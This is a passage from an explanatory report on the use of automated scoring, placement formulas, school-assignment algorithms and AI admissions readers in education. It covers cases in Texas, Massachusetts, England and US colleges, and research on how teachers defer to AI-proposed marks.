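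Researchers have found this kind of weakness by giving programs deliberately bad essays. Lottridge and colleagues, cited by Ofqual, found that shuffled words, off-topic essays and on-topic nonsense in complex language fooled engines built on the language model BERT more easily than an older engine. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, worries that teachers may feel pushed to teach formulaic writing that suits the algorithm.

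High agreement with human examiners is also evidence of good marking only if the examiners' marks are sound. If examiners share an unjustified preference for a certain style, a program trained on their marks will copy that preference, which will raise its kappa.

When two examiners disagree, the cause is often a quirk of one of them, and other students' essays go to examiners with different quirks. But when a program's marks differ from examiners' marks because it deducts too many for spelling, every student who spells badly is affected. If some groups of students make more spelling mistakes than others, the program may lower their results across a whole country while the average mark stays the same.

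Ofqual's paper uses the assessment researcher David Williamson's distinction between predicting the mark an examiner would give and measuring the quality of the writing. Agreement between a program's marks and examiners' marks is evidence only that the program can predict those marks. The program could still be ignoring the second half of a student's essay. To find out, an exam board would have to investigate what the program responds to, for instance by having subject experts study which parts of an essay raise or lower the mark.

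Asking a language model to justify its mark does not solve the problem, because the explanation may sound sensible but have little to do with how the model arrived at the mark.

### Tests of language models

The tests of language models in Ofqual's paper mostly date from 2024, and their results depend on the task. Henkel and colleagues found that GPT-4, with no special training, marked short answers about a reading passage as well as expert human markers. They recommended it for low-stakes use. Casabianca and colleagues examined generative AI on a high-stakes writing test and judged the evidence too weak to justify reporting its scores unless an older engine or human markers also contributed.

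A model can give the same piece of work different marks if it marks it more than once. Tate and colleagues lowered a setting called temperature, which should make a model's answers less random, but for some models and groups of students the marks varied more. A company can also update its model without notice, so an exam board might test one version in March and unknowingly mark with another in June.

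Johnson and Zhang tested whether GPT-4o marks some groups of students differently from others. They compared the average gap between GPT-4o's mark and the human mark across groups. If a program marked one group half a mark too low and another exactly right, this comparison would reveal the difference even if both groups wrote equally well. They found differences by race and ethnicity but could not work out which aspects of the essays caused them. GPT-4o was also better at predicting the writer's ethnicity than the essay's score.

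Older engines had similar problems. In *Statement from Les Perelman, Ph.D., to MA BESE on “Automated Test Scoring”*, Perelman told the Massachusetts education board about two studies in which Educational Testing Service researchers examined the organisation's own scoring engine. The engine gave native Mandarin speakers significantly higher scores than human readers did, and it penalised African American writers. Perelman is a committed critic of automated scoring, but these findings came from the engine's developer.

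Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the older tests are weak evidence of how accurately today's models mark. The methods used in those tests remain useful, because a more accurate model could still mark some groups of students differently from others. Results from one exam also may not apply to another with different questions and students.

### Texas

Texas has used an automated engine since December 2023 to score most written answers in its state tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). The engine analyses features such as grammar, spelling, sentence variety and meaning. It was trained on 3,000 responses that had each gone through two rounds of human scoring, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). Only people score answers in Spanish, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023).

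In spring 2024, the state scored about 9.7 million answers in reading and writing, including short answers and essays. The Texas Education Agency describes the process as follows:

1. The engine scores every answer.
2. It gives zero to answers that meet certain rules, and nobody reads them. The rules cover blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", answers mostly in Spanish, text repeated over and over, essays of eight words or fewer and essays that copy at least 80% of their text from the test.
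3. About 10% of answers go to human scorers at random.
4. Answers with unfamiliar vocabulary or an odd pattern of scores go to expert human scorers.
5. Answers go to human scorers if the engine's confidence in its own score is in the lowest tenth.

The human scorers do not see the engine's score, and their score replaces it. During the test period, the state retrained the engine on the random sample and had it rescore every answer, which reduces the risk of judging this year's students by the habits of earlier markers. Because both the original and retrained versions could send answers to people, human scorers marked about 28% of answers, and the engine determined the score for the other 72%.

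The plain rules have the most authority in this system. In third grade (about age eight or nine), the rules gave zeros to almost 16% of essays, or about 56,000, without anybody reading them. Many of these zeros must have been right, since an essay of a few words cannot earn much under the scoring guide.

All the questions met the state's criteria for agreement in the random sample. Cambium Assessment, which makes the engine, ran this evaluation itself, so an independent evaluation would be stronger evidence.

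Automated scoring appealed to Texas mainly because it cost less. The state had just added essays for every grade and estimated that using only people would take four to five times as many scorers and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). The Texas Tribune reported that the number of temporary scorers would fall from about 6,000 in 2023 to fewer than 2,000 in 2024.

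School districts soon disputed the results. A district or parent can request a human rescore for $50, and the state waives the fee if the score changes. In 2025, the state had received about 21,600 requests by late July, out of more than 3 million reading tests, and nearly 6,200 scores had gone up. In Dallas, scores went up on 35% of the 5,420 tests that the district submitted.

These figures are not error rates, because districts choose the tests most likely to improve and the state does not let a rescore lower a result. If a second human scorer raised 20% of a first human scorer's marks and lowered another 20%, simply because essays are hard to mark, a fifth of rescored tests would still go up.

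The third-grade results are harder to explain this way. Rescoring raised 85% of roughly 450 third-grade scores from Dallas, and in nearly 40% of cases the student gained at least four points out of ten. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted for rescoring. Third grade also had the largest share of automatic zeros in 2024, but the rescoring figures do not show whether those zeros are connected to the score increases.

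Several districts had sued the state, partly over computer scoring, and lost in July 2025. The court accepted the state's expert evidence that the scoring was reliable. Chief Justice Scott Brister also pointed out that a rescore can show that a person and the engine disagree, but not which of them is right. The same limit applies to kappa.

That argument is sound, but one of the two scores still determines what happens to the student. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, rescoring moved seven students from fail to pass on their English test. Some no longer needed a remedial class, and one could stay in an athletics period with the basketball team. The principal doubted that many parents there would risk $50, so these students' appeals depended on the district's willingness to pay.

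### Massachusetts

In July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, Massachusetts, compared students' essays from the state test with their preliminary scores and noticed that some scores did not match the quality of the writing. An assistant superintendent re-rated three of these essays. Her ratings differed from the preliminary scores by one point on the first essay and two points on the second. She gave the third a six out of seven, though it had originally received a zero.

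Boston.com told the story in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The district informed the state, and the testing contractor, Cognia, found that a technical problem had affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays. Cognia had the affected essays scored again, and the scores of randomly chosen batches got a second look. The state said that it had resolved the problem by early August, before families normally receive the full reports. (It also said that the error affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would be nearly ten per district.)

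Massachusetts had tested automated scoring extensively. The state's education department reported that automated scores agreed very closely with expert scores in a pilot on one essay question from 2017, and it then had an engine rescore nearly 400,000 answers from the 2018 tests (Massachusetts DESE, 2019). Such trials show how well an engine marks when it works as intended, but they do not protect against a technical fault years later.

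People also scored 10% of the essays as a check in 2025. If those essays were chosen at random, they would have included about 140 of the faulty scores among some 75,000 essays. Anyone looking only at average agreement could easily miss so few. A rule that sent every large gap between the machine's score and the person's to a supervisor would have been more likely to find them, because a zero for an essay worth six stands out regardless of how many essays are checked.

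The correction worked because Massachusetts shows schools preliminary results and gives them time to report problems, and because the teacher knew her students' writing. Neither the sample nor a confidence score could replace that knowledge. An exam board that sends results directly to families would have to rely on students to notice such errors.

### The case for machine marking

Human marking is less careful than students may imagine. In England, exam boards have to mark millions of scripts in a short period, and a second examiner normally reads an answer only as part of quality checks or after a challenge. An essay may have several legitimate marks, so the result depends partly on which examiner marks it. A feature-based engine, by contrast, gives the same essay the same mark every time.

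Software can also make marking errors easier to correct. When Texas retrained its engine, it could rescore millions of answers with the new version. If an exam board discovered in July that its examiners had misunderstood a question, it would struggle to have them mark everything again before results day.

Saving time and money can benefit students too. Faster results give schools more time to plan how to help them, and lower costs may let a state include essays where it would otherwise use multiple-choice questions. Automated scoring is already established in the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test for postgraduate study, and the Test of English as a Foreign Language. These exams repeatedly test similar skills in similar groups of people, so detailed checks of the software are worth the effort.

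Nobody can directly observe how a human examiner reaches a mark, which weakens the objection that AI marking is opaque. Zerilli and colleagues, whom Ofqual cites, argue that critics hold AI to a higher standard than people. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure replies that institutions surround individual judgement with procedures to catch mistakes. Exam boards, for example, train examiners, compare their marks and handle complaints. Maclure's point is a good reason to compare whole marking systems, but it doesn't rule out AI, since a board can also set up procedures to catch software's mistakes.

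Each advantage has a limit. A prompted language model may be less consistent than older engines. Checking a program properly for a particular exam takes time and money, and Casabianca and colleagues warn that this may use up much of the expected saving. Teachers who work as examiners also bring what they learn back to their classrooms. If boards stop hiring them, fewer people will understand how marking works, and fewer could take over if the software failed during the exam season.

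### Ofqual's rule on AI as sole marker

Ofqual banned AI as the sole marker of students' work in September 2023, partly because it defines an assessor as "a person" who uses criteria to judge a student's level. Gateway Qualifications, an awarding organisation, explains this in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* and applies the ban to all its qualifications, including those where the school or college does the marking.

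Ofqual could reword the definition, so the definition alone cannot show that human marking is better. Ofqual argues more broadly that marking requires academic judgement, and that current AI systems can produce marks similar to those of human markers without exercising it. Better software could eventually overcome this objection if judgement matters because it makes marks more accurate, but not if students are owed a reader who understands what they wrote.

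Bauckham (2026), Ofqual's chief regulator, wrote in *Ofqual boss*, an article for Tes, that students legitimately expect trained examiners to mark their work. In his view, even a technically perfect system would fail if people did not understand how it worked or who was responsible for its mistakes. This worry has a precedent in England's 2020 dispute over calculated grades.

In its policy paper, Ofqual (2024) adds that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make marking unfair. According to the working paper, bias may be especially damaging to trust. People tend to tolerate some random error in exams because it favours nobody in particular, but they are much less forgiving of errors that systematically favour some students. Such errors would defeat the purpose of awarding opportunities through exams.

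Bauckham also argues that AI makes marks harder to challenge. This is only partly convincing, because an examiner can re-mark an essay without knowing how the software marked it, as human scorers do in Texas. But a student first has to decide whether a challenge is worthwhile. Although she can compare her answer with a mark scheme, she may not know what to dispute without an explanation of the mark.

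It is not fully clear from the rule how much human marking is enough. Ofqual usually describes it as a rule against AI as the "sole" marker, but at one point the working paper says that using AI as a "sole or primary marker" would break its regulations. Under the wider wording, an exam board in England could not copy Texas, where people determine more than a quarter of the scores. Ofqual calls the necessary degree of human involvement an open regulatory question.

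The rule appears unchanged as of early December 2026. In a December 2025 consultation, Ofqual welcomed a greater role for carefully used AI in improving exam papers and marking, but the ban remained in the working paper that followed in January. Ofqual's most recent message to exam boards on AI, *Letter to awarding organisations about misuse of AI and wearable technology* (Bauckham, 2026), concerns coursework and cheating. Boards may still use AI to train examiners and check their marks, and Ofqual encourages more research on such checks.

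## Systems that place, admit and assign students

A student can dispute an essay mark by pointing to her essay, but she has nothing comparable to point to when a college puts her in remedial maths because a program predicts she will fail the regular course, or when a city gives the last place at her favourite school to someone who lives closer.

### Judging, predicting and applying a rule

Marking is a judgement about work a student has already done. Course placement usually relies on a prediction of how a student will do later, based on how earlier students with similar records did. School assignment mostly applies a rule. The education authority publishes the criteria in advance, such as distance from the school, and then uses them to allocate places.

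Software can do each of these without a person, but people have different reasons to object.

| Task | Question | What counts as an error | An objection that more accurate software would not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | How good is this essay? | The mark does not fit the work | The student wants a person to read what she wrote |
| Prediction | Will she pass this course? | Students pass more or less often than predicted | The college should let her try |
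| Rule | Who has the first claim to this place? | The program used wrong data or departed from the rule | Distance should not decide who gets into a good school |

Errors in predictions are the hardest to find. An examiner can re-mark an essay, and anyone with the data can reapply a rule. But once a college has put a student in remedial maths, nobody can observe whether she would have passed the regular course that term.

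### A formula for course placement

Community colleges in the United States admit almost anyone who has finished high school. Many then require remedial courses for students who seem unprepared. These courses cost tuition but do not count towards a degree. Colleges have traditionally used a standardised test to decide who needs remedial courses.

Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez (2024), in *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students*, compared such a test with a formula at seven community colleges in New York State. They built the formula separately for each college and subject:

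1. They took the records of earlier students who had gone straight into the college-level course.
2. They estimated how well high school grades, test scores and other facts, such as the number of years since high school, predicted a grade of C or better in that course.
3. They used the resulting weights to calculate each new student's probability of success.
4. They showed each college how many students would enter the course at various cut-offs, and how many of those would probably pass.
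5. The college's teaching staff chose the cut-off.

The formula was only a weighted sum, partly because the colleges' placement software could not run anything much more complicated.

The cut-off matters as much as the formula. Bergman and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the test lets 40% of students into college-level English, and 60% of them pass. If the college instead uses the formula and admits everyone with at least a 45% chance of passing, 75% of students get in and 60% of them still pass. The pass rate is higher than the cut-off because most of these students have a better chance than the minimum. In the experiment, staff generally chose cut-offs that would keep pass rates unchanged. Staff therefore decided how much risk of failure to accept, and the formula then determined which students got in.

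The old records showed college-level course results only for students whose test scores had qualified them for the course, so the formula had to extrapolate to students with lower scores. This is known as the selective labels problem. Bergman and colleagues could measure its effect at one college, because nearly every student there would have entered the course under at least one of the two systems. The problem nearly doubled the prediction error in English but hardly affected it in maths. A college that tests a formula only on its old records could therefore badly misjudge how well it works.

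### What the formula changed

The experiment included 12,526 students who entered the colleges between 2016 and 2018. The colleges used the formula to place a randomly chosen half of them and the test alone to place the rest. Neither the students nor their instructors knew which method the college had used. The US government's What Works Clearinghouse (2021), which reviews education research, found that the experiment met its standards without reservations.

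| Effect of using the formula instead of the test | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Students whose placement changed | 23% | 55% |
| Share of these who moved to a higher course | 67% | 90% |
| Increase in students placed in the college-level course | 6.6 points | 32 points |
| Increase in students who took it in the first term | 2.6 points | 14 points |
| Increase in students who passed it in the first term | 1.9 points | 7 points |

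Although more students entered college-level courses, they passed about the same share of their college-level credits as the other group (63% compared with 64%). The formula also seems to have been a better basis for placement. Students who would have qualified only under the formula passed more often than those who would have qualified only under the test, by 10 percentage points in maths and 12 in English.

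Bergman and colleagues found that placement in college-level courses rose for every group they examined, except men in maths. Black students gained more than White students in English, and Hispanic students gained less than White students in maths.

Because placement rates can differ fairly when one group is better prepared than another, Bergman and colleagues also compared students who were equally likely to pass, using the college where they could observe nearly everyone. Under the test, Black students were about 15 percentage points less likely to enter college-level maths than equally qualified White students. Under the formula, the gap was 6 to 7 points. The gap between men and women fell from 13 points to about 2. In English, Black students' disadvantage fell from 21 points to almost nothing. Neither the test nor the formula used race or sex, so leaving out this information does not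 guarantee equal treatment.

### Better prediction or easier entry?

*The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment* (Kopko, Daniels and Cullinan, 2023) followed the students for four and a half years. Students placed by the formula were still about 2 percentage points more likely to have completed college-level English with at least a C. In maths, the advantage disappeared after the first term. The formula did not significantly increase the share of students who earned a degree or certificate or moved to a four-year college. It also did not narrow the gaps in course completion between groups, despite its effect on placement.

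These averages include many students whose placement was the same under both systems. The effects were larger for the rest:

| Students whom the formula moved | Completed college-level maths | Completed college-level English |
|---|---|---|
| Up, from the remedial to the college-level course | 8 points more often | 7 points more often |
| Down, from the college-level to the remedial course | 5 points less often | 7 points less often |

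The second row suggests that good placement takes more than accurate prediction. The students the formula moved down had good test scores but fairly weak school grades. The formula may have been right that many of them would struggle, but they did worse after a remedial course than similar students who skipped it.

The formula predicted whether a student would pass the college-level course, but the student needs to know which course would leave her better off. A student with only a 40% chance of passing may still gain more from taking it than from a remedial course. Bergman and colleagues estimated that only about 10% of students benefited from remedial courses in maths and 6% in English, measured by total credits.

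Litschwartz, Cullinan and Hill (2024), in *College Course Placement Based on Multiple Measures Assessment*, combined the New York data with data from a similar trial in Minnesota and Wisconsin, covering 29,999 students at 12 colleges. They conclude that the gains came from letting more students into college-level courses, not from better predictions. This was true even for students with weak high school grades. A college could therefore get much of the benefit without an algorithm by lowering the pass mark on its old test.

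The formula can still be useful if a college has a good reason to limit entry to a course, because it chose who gets in more accurately and with smaller gaps between equally qualified students. But a vendor can show a college that a placement tool predicts well without showing that its placements help anyone.

### Who could change a placement

The colleges enforced remedial placements through their registration systems. Litschwartz and colleagues explain that students placed in a remedial course had to complete it before they could register for the college-level one, unless a special appeal lifted the block. For these students, the placement was at step 5 of the five-step scale. They could still choose not to take the remedial course, and many students took no maths or English course at all after learning their placement.

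Advisers had little room to intervene. At first, some saw a student's test scores next to the placement and felt torn about which to follow, especially when one would have put the student in a higher course. The colleges responded by removing the scores from the advisers' reports, and most advisers then followed the placement. This made the experiment cleaner and the advisers' work easier, but it also removed information that might have led an adviser to question a result. Students no longer saw their test scores either, and some did not understand how the college had placed them, which would make it harder for them to appeal.

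The teaching staff therefore had much authority over the cut-off but almost none over individual students. Even their authority over the cut-off was hard to maintain after the study. Ganga reports in *The Evolution of Multiple Measures Placement at CAPR Study Colleges* that staff struggled to maintain the formulas without the researchers' help. Westchester Community College stopped using its formula when a new version of the placement test replaced the one in the historical data. At Onondaga Community College, the writing coordinator Malkiel Choseed and his colleagues received the formula on a sheet of paper and could not understand it.

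Onondaga replaced the formula with a rule that sent students with a high school average of at least 85 directly into college English and let the others take a writing test. The college later lowered the threshold to 75. The rule probably uses the available information less well than the formula did, but a student can check her own placement in a few seconds, and a teacher who thinks 75 is too high knows which number to dispute.

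### Three students and two schools

The school place a student gets depends on what other families want, so a rule for assigning places can't just compare each student with a threshold. Many cities use deferred acceptance, a procedure that the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Families rank schools, and each school has a priority order for its applicants. A computer then makes provisional offers and revises them until no rejected student has another school left to apply to.

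Suppose Amira, Ben and Chloe are applying to two schools, North and South, which have one place each. North gives priority to students with a sibling at the school, then to those who live closest. South considers only distance. Chloe has a brother at North.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira's choices | North | South | |
| Ben's choices | North | South | |
| Chloe's choices | South | North | |
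| North's priority order | Chloe | Amira | Ben |
| South's priority order | Ben | Chloe | Amira |

The procedure takes four rounds:

1. Amira and Ben apply to North, and Chloe applies to South. North provisionally accepts Amira, who has priority over Ben, and rejects him. South provisionally accepts Chloe.
2. Ben applies to South, his second choice. He has priority over Chloe, so South accepts him and rejects her.
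3. Chloe applies to North. Because of her brother she has priority over Amira, so North accepts her and rejects Amira.
4. Amira applies to South, which keeps Ben and rejects her.

Amira has no schools left on her list, so the provisional offers become final. Chloe goes to North, Ben goes to South, and the city has to find Amira a place elsewhere.

The acceptances are "deferred" because no offer is final until the end. If the schools had made final offers in the first round, Amira would have got North and Chloe South, leaving Ben without a place. He would have done better to hide his real preference and put South first. Under deferred acceptance, a family cannot get a better school by misstating its preferences, as long as the form has room for every school it would accept. This helps families who lack the time or contacts to work out a strategy.

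The result can still look strange, because Ben and Chloe would both like to swap schools. But if they did, Ben would be at North while Amira, who has priority over him there, would have no place at any school. Deferred acceptance rules out such cases, even when this leaves other students with a school they like less. The algorithm applies this rule but does not determine whether it is fair.

The program determines every student's place, but it has no discretion to choose between permitted outcomes. The same lists, places and priorities always produce the same result, which a parent with the full data and enough time could work out on paper. A city can add a random lottery number to separate students with equal priority, but this does not give the program discretion, because nobody chooses the number.

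The people who write the priorities hold the discretion. If North dropped its sibling rule and considered only distance, its order might be Amira, Ben, Chloe. Amira would then keep her first choice, Ben would still go to South, and Chloe would have no place. This one rule in the admissions policy determines whether Amira or Chloe gets a place, although the program runs the same way in either case.

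An appeal against a rule differs from an appeal against a prediction. Amira's parents can show that the city has the wrong address for her, or argue that her circumstances justify an exception, if the policy allows any. But showing that she would do very well at North would not help, because the procedure did not use any prediction of how she would do. If both schools are full, a successful appeal means that one of them has to take an extra student or withdraw another child's offer. This is a good reason to let families check their addresses and other data before the program runs.

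### England's calculated grades in 2020

In March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the coronavirus. They included A levels, which most students take at 18 and which universities use for admission. Students still needed grades, so exam boards calculated them using a method that Ofqual had chosen.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method. For each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would most likely have achieved, and ranked the students from strongest to weakest. The exam boards then took these steps:

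1. They worked out what share of the school's students had received each grade in that subject in recent years.
2. They adjusted these shares if the new students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors.
3. They gave out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

One of Ofqual's examples is a school that had 89 students in a subject over three years. The table applies their results to a new class of 30 with similar earlier exam results. It rounds to whole students and leaves out later adjustments made to keep national standards in line.

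| Grade | Earlier students | New students | Positions in the teachers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 6 | 2 | 1–2 |
| A | 11 | 4 | 3–6 |
| B | 21 | 7 | 7–13 |
| C | 28 | 9 | 14–22 |
| D | 13 | 5 | 23–27 |
| E | 6 | 2 | 28–29 |
| Ungraded | 4 | 1 | 30 |

The student in seventh place gets a B even if her teachers are sure she would have earned an A. The student ranked last gets no grade, even if he is much better than the four who failed in earlier years. In a group of this size, the calculation uses the teachers' ranking of students but not the grades they proposed. A student's earlier exam results count only as part of the class's results.

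Ofqual had reasons not to use teachers' grades alone. Those grades would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, because most teachers had predicted how a student would perform on a good day. Some schools had also been more generous than others, so students with cautious teachers would have lost out. A school's past results offered a common standard but were unreliable for very small groups, so the method gave more weight to teachers' grades there. Since those grades tended to be generous, students in small classes had an advantage.

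Exam boards issued the calculated grades on 13 August. Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) reported that the boards had lowered 39.1% of teachers' A-level grades and raised only 2.26%. Of the final grades, 96.4% were within one grade of the teacher's, but a student who needed an A and got a B could still lose a university place.

Ofqual's tests on 2019 data had a similar weakness. Excluding schools with fewer than ten students in a subject, the method placed more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. The tests also assumed that teachers had ranked their students correctly. Based on these figures, Ofqual considered the method about as accurate as ordinary marking.

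The effect of the 2020 A-level grade adjustments on poorer students depends on which grades are compared. Carr (2020), in *A level results 2020*, reported that poorer students' grades had fallen more than those of better-off students. Ofqual replied in *Annex Q* (2020) that the adjustments were similar overall, but larger for better-off students at A and A* and larger for poorer students at lower grades. Ofqual found no evidence that the method had introduced bias, but a method can be statistically unbiased on average and still mark down a strong student at a school with weak past results.

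Students protested, and many had already lost university places. On 17 August, four days after results day, Ofqual and the government stopped treating the calculated grades as final. Students instead received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to FE News' *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, acknowledged that the calculated grades had caused anguish and damaged public confidence, and that expecting schools to appeal against wrong grades just before a new term had burdened teachers.

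The method consisted of percentages, a table of earlier results and a ranked list. It was far simpler than any language model, and a spreadsheet could do most of the calculations for one school. Even so, its output became a student's grade unless someone appealed, which puts the method at step 5.

The calculated grades also mixed the three tasks. An A level grade is normally based on a judgement of the student's work, but here nobody had marked any exams. The exam boards predicted the grades for a whole school, then used a fixed rule to divide them among its students. This helps explain much of the anger. A more accurate prediction would have given more students the right grade, but each student's result would still have depended on how earlier students at the school had done.

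### An AI reader for application essays

Universities that choose their students often judge each applicant's essay, predict how well the applicant will do and apply eligibility rules. Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) reports that admissions offices across the United States are using AI to read essays and check transcripts, and names Virginia Tech and the California Institute of Technology as examples.

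Virginia Tech received 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025. Until the 2025–26 admissions round, two people scored each application essay. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) explain that in that round, one person and one AI model score each essay on a 12-point scale. If the two scores differ by more than two points, a second person reads the essay. Admissions staff make all final decisions.

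If a reader gives an essay 9 points, a second person has to read it when the model gives it 6, but not when the model gives it 7. Under the old system, two human readers could differ by as much as four points before a third person stepped in, so the university has become stricter about disagreement.

It describes the model as "designed to confirm, not replace, the human reader's score". That is true of the first reader, but the model replaces the second reader whenever the scores are close. In the decision to admit a student, the model is at step 2 because it only gives staff information. In the smaller decision about whether another person should read the essay, the model's score determines the outcome. As with AI that checks examiners' marks, an essay that both the reader and the model underrate is not read again.

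Virginia Tech (2025) says it spent three years developing and testing this approach with its own researchers. The new process also lets the university send decisions earlier without raising application fees. Evidence from outside the university would still be useful, particularly on whether the model and the human readers tend to make the same mistakes.

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) has described its use of AI in vaguer terms than Virginia Tech. After a student newspaper reported that UNC was using AI to evaluate applicants' grammar and writing style, the university updated its admissions website. According to Fortune (2025), the site now says that AI programs provide "data points" about essays and school transcripts, and that trained people evaluate every application. This description doesn't specify how much the data points count or what happens when a reader disagrees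 with them. Virginia Tech's two-point rule at least partly covers these questions.

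## When human review leaves the decision with a person

Like Virginia Tech and UNC, many schools, exam boards and software companies assure students that people remain in charge. Such assurances rest on a short argument:

1. A person reviews each of the system's outputs before it takes effect.
2. The reviewer can depart from the output, and does so when there is good reason.
3. Therefore the person makes the decision, and the system only helps.

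Anyone with access to the procedures can check whether a person reviews each output. In Texas, for example, people scored only about 28% of the written answers in 2024. Checking whether reviewers overrule the output when they should is much harder, because it depends on both what they are allowed to do and what they actually do. A teacher has formal authority over a mark if the rules and the software let her change it, and effective authority if she would change it when it was wrong.

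A teacher can have effective authority without ever disagreeing with the program. Suppose she reads thirty essays and confirms every proposed mark because she would have given the same one, while her colleague confirms thirty marks without opening an essay. The gradebook looks the same in both cases, but only the first teacher would have noticed a wrong mark.

The main threat to effective authority is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead them to reject it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Ziadeh and Knoche found that some studies of AI advice showed clear automation bias while others showed little or none, even when the systems had similar levels of automation. A school therefore can't assume it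 knows whether its reviewers defer to the software.

### Teachers and a wrong mark

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 teachers in Greece reviewed a mark that was deliberately wrong. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 in one version of the exercise, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the other, where only one was. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that the 5 came from a colleague, and told the rest that it came from an AI system. They then asked each teacher for their own mark.

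| Proposed mark of 5 | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Teachers raised overly harsh marks by less when they thought the marks came from AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.50. When marks were too lenient, believing they came from AI made no detectable difference to how much teachers corrected them.

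The label had a modest effect compared with how far both groups remained from the fair mark. The proposed mark was three points off, and the teachers' marks were still about 1.5 to 2 points off on average, even though the teachers could see which answers were right. However, every teacher saw a proposed mark, so the experiment does not show how much of the remaining gap was due to seeing one. Some teachers may have felt that a student with one correct answer deserved more than 2.

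The AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology, although the differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain. A school might well choose such teachers to try out a marking program.

The reason the label mattered is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' belief in the AI's ability, but on average the teachers rated the AI's ability lower than a colleague's. They also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so the ratings may partly justify that choice.

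The task was easier than real marking because the teachers didn't have to judge the answers themselves. When marking a difficult essay with little time, they might rely more on the AI or on their own reading.

### Explanations can make errors more convincing

Vendors often offer explanations as a remedy for automation bias. A teacher who can see why a program gave an essay 9 out of 10 should be able to spot a bad reason. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on a smaller judgement, whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. The participants were 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online. GPT-4 supplied the verdicts and explanations, and the researchers chose the examples so that it was wrong in four out of every twenty.

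The table shows how often people made the wrong judgement on the examples where the AI was wrong.

| What people saw | Trained tutors | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| No AI verdict | 52% | 54% |
| AI verdict | 66% | 76% |
| AI verdict with key words highlighted | 65% | 79% |
| AI verdict with a written explanation | 75% | 80% |
| AI verdict with both | 72% | 84% |

These examples were hard, and tutors got about half of them wrong even without AI. Seeing the wrong verdict raised their error rate by 14 percentage points, and a written explanation raised it by another 9. Across the whole experiment, written explanations made tutors more likely to follow wrong advice, while highlighting had no clear effect. Tutors also spent longer on each example when they had a written explanation to read, about 10 seconds compared with 6 when they saw only the verdict.

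In the same experiment, tutors rejected the AI's wrong verdicts more often than the other participants did, but they also rejected more of its correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 70% without AI and 73% with a verdict and written explanation. They would have reached 80% by following the AI every time. This is a problem for the argument that people should review AI output mainly because review improves accuracy.

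*The X-AIssessment Assistant*, by Keulemans, Meller and colleagues, describes a prototype that scores an essay on each marking criterion and explains each score. The teacher has to accept or edit every score, partly to prevent automation bias. Seven university teaching assistants tried it in 2026. One said of the scores for language and referencing style, "You can almost blindly accept it." Some of them still preferred to leave language to the AI after learning that it agreed with human markers less on language than on content. Four of the seven worried that reading all the explanations would take too long. The group is too small to show how common these views are, but their comments show how a teacher could formally approve every score and still leave the language scores to the program.

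Even when explanations are short, the effort needed to make a correction can affect whether reviewers make it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and people who liked AI corrected fewer than those who did not. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which analyses such a task, found that sceptics also changed more correct labels but were still more accurate overall. A marking program that accepts a mark with one click but requires a written reason for changing it may therefore discourage corrections, although the reason might be useful if a student appeals.

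### Marking before seeing the AI's mark

A teacher who forms her own view before seeing a proposed mark can avoid being influenced by it. Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) reports on a year-long pilot in British colleges and universities. Jisc, which supports them with digital technology, required a person to oversee all AI marking and feedback. Some educators were still swayed by the AI's comments, and there was a risk that they would glance at the essay and click "next". Jisc points out that this is not simply laziness, since the pilot was meant to save time and a teacher who checks everything thoroughly may save none.

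Jisc found that "dual marking" worked well. The educator reads the work and notes its main strengths and weaknesses before seeing the AI's draft feedback. The AI checks the detailed criteria and writes up the comments, so the educator can still save some time. A university computing course described in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) follows a stricter order. Its teaching assistants finish grading before they see the AI's draft feedback for the student, so the draft can affect the grade only if they go back and change it.

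In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), ten trainee teachers and five experienced teachers in China marked 50 English essays, then saw the AI's score, its confidence and an explanation, and could revise their marks. The trainees' agreement with the reference marks, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, rose from 0.53 to 0.66. The experienced teachers' agreement rose from 0.71 to 0.77, higher than the AI's 0.73, but with only five teachers this increase may be due to chance.

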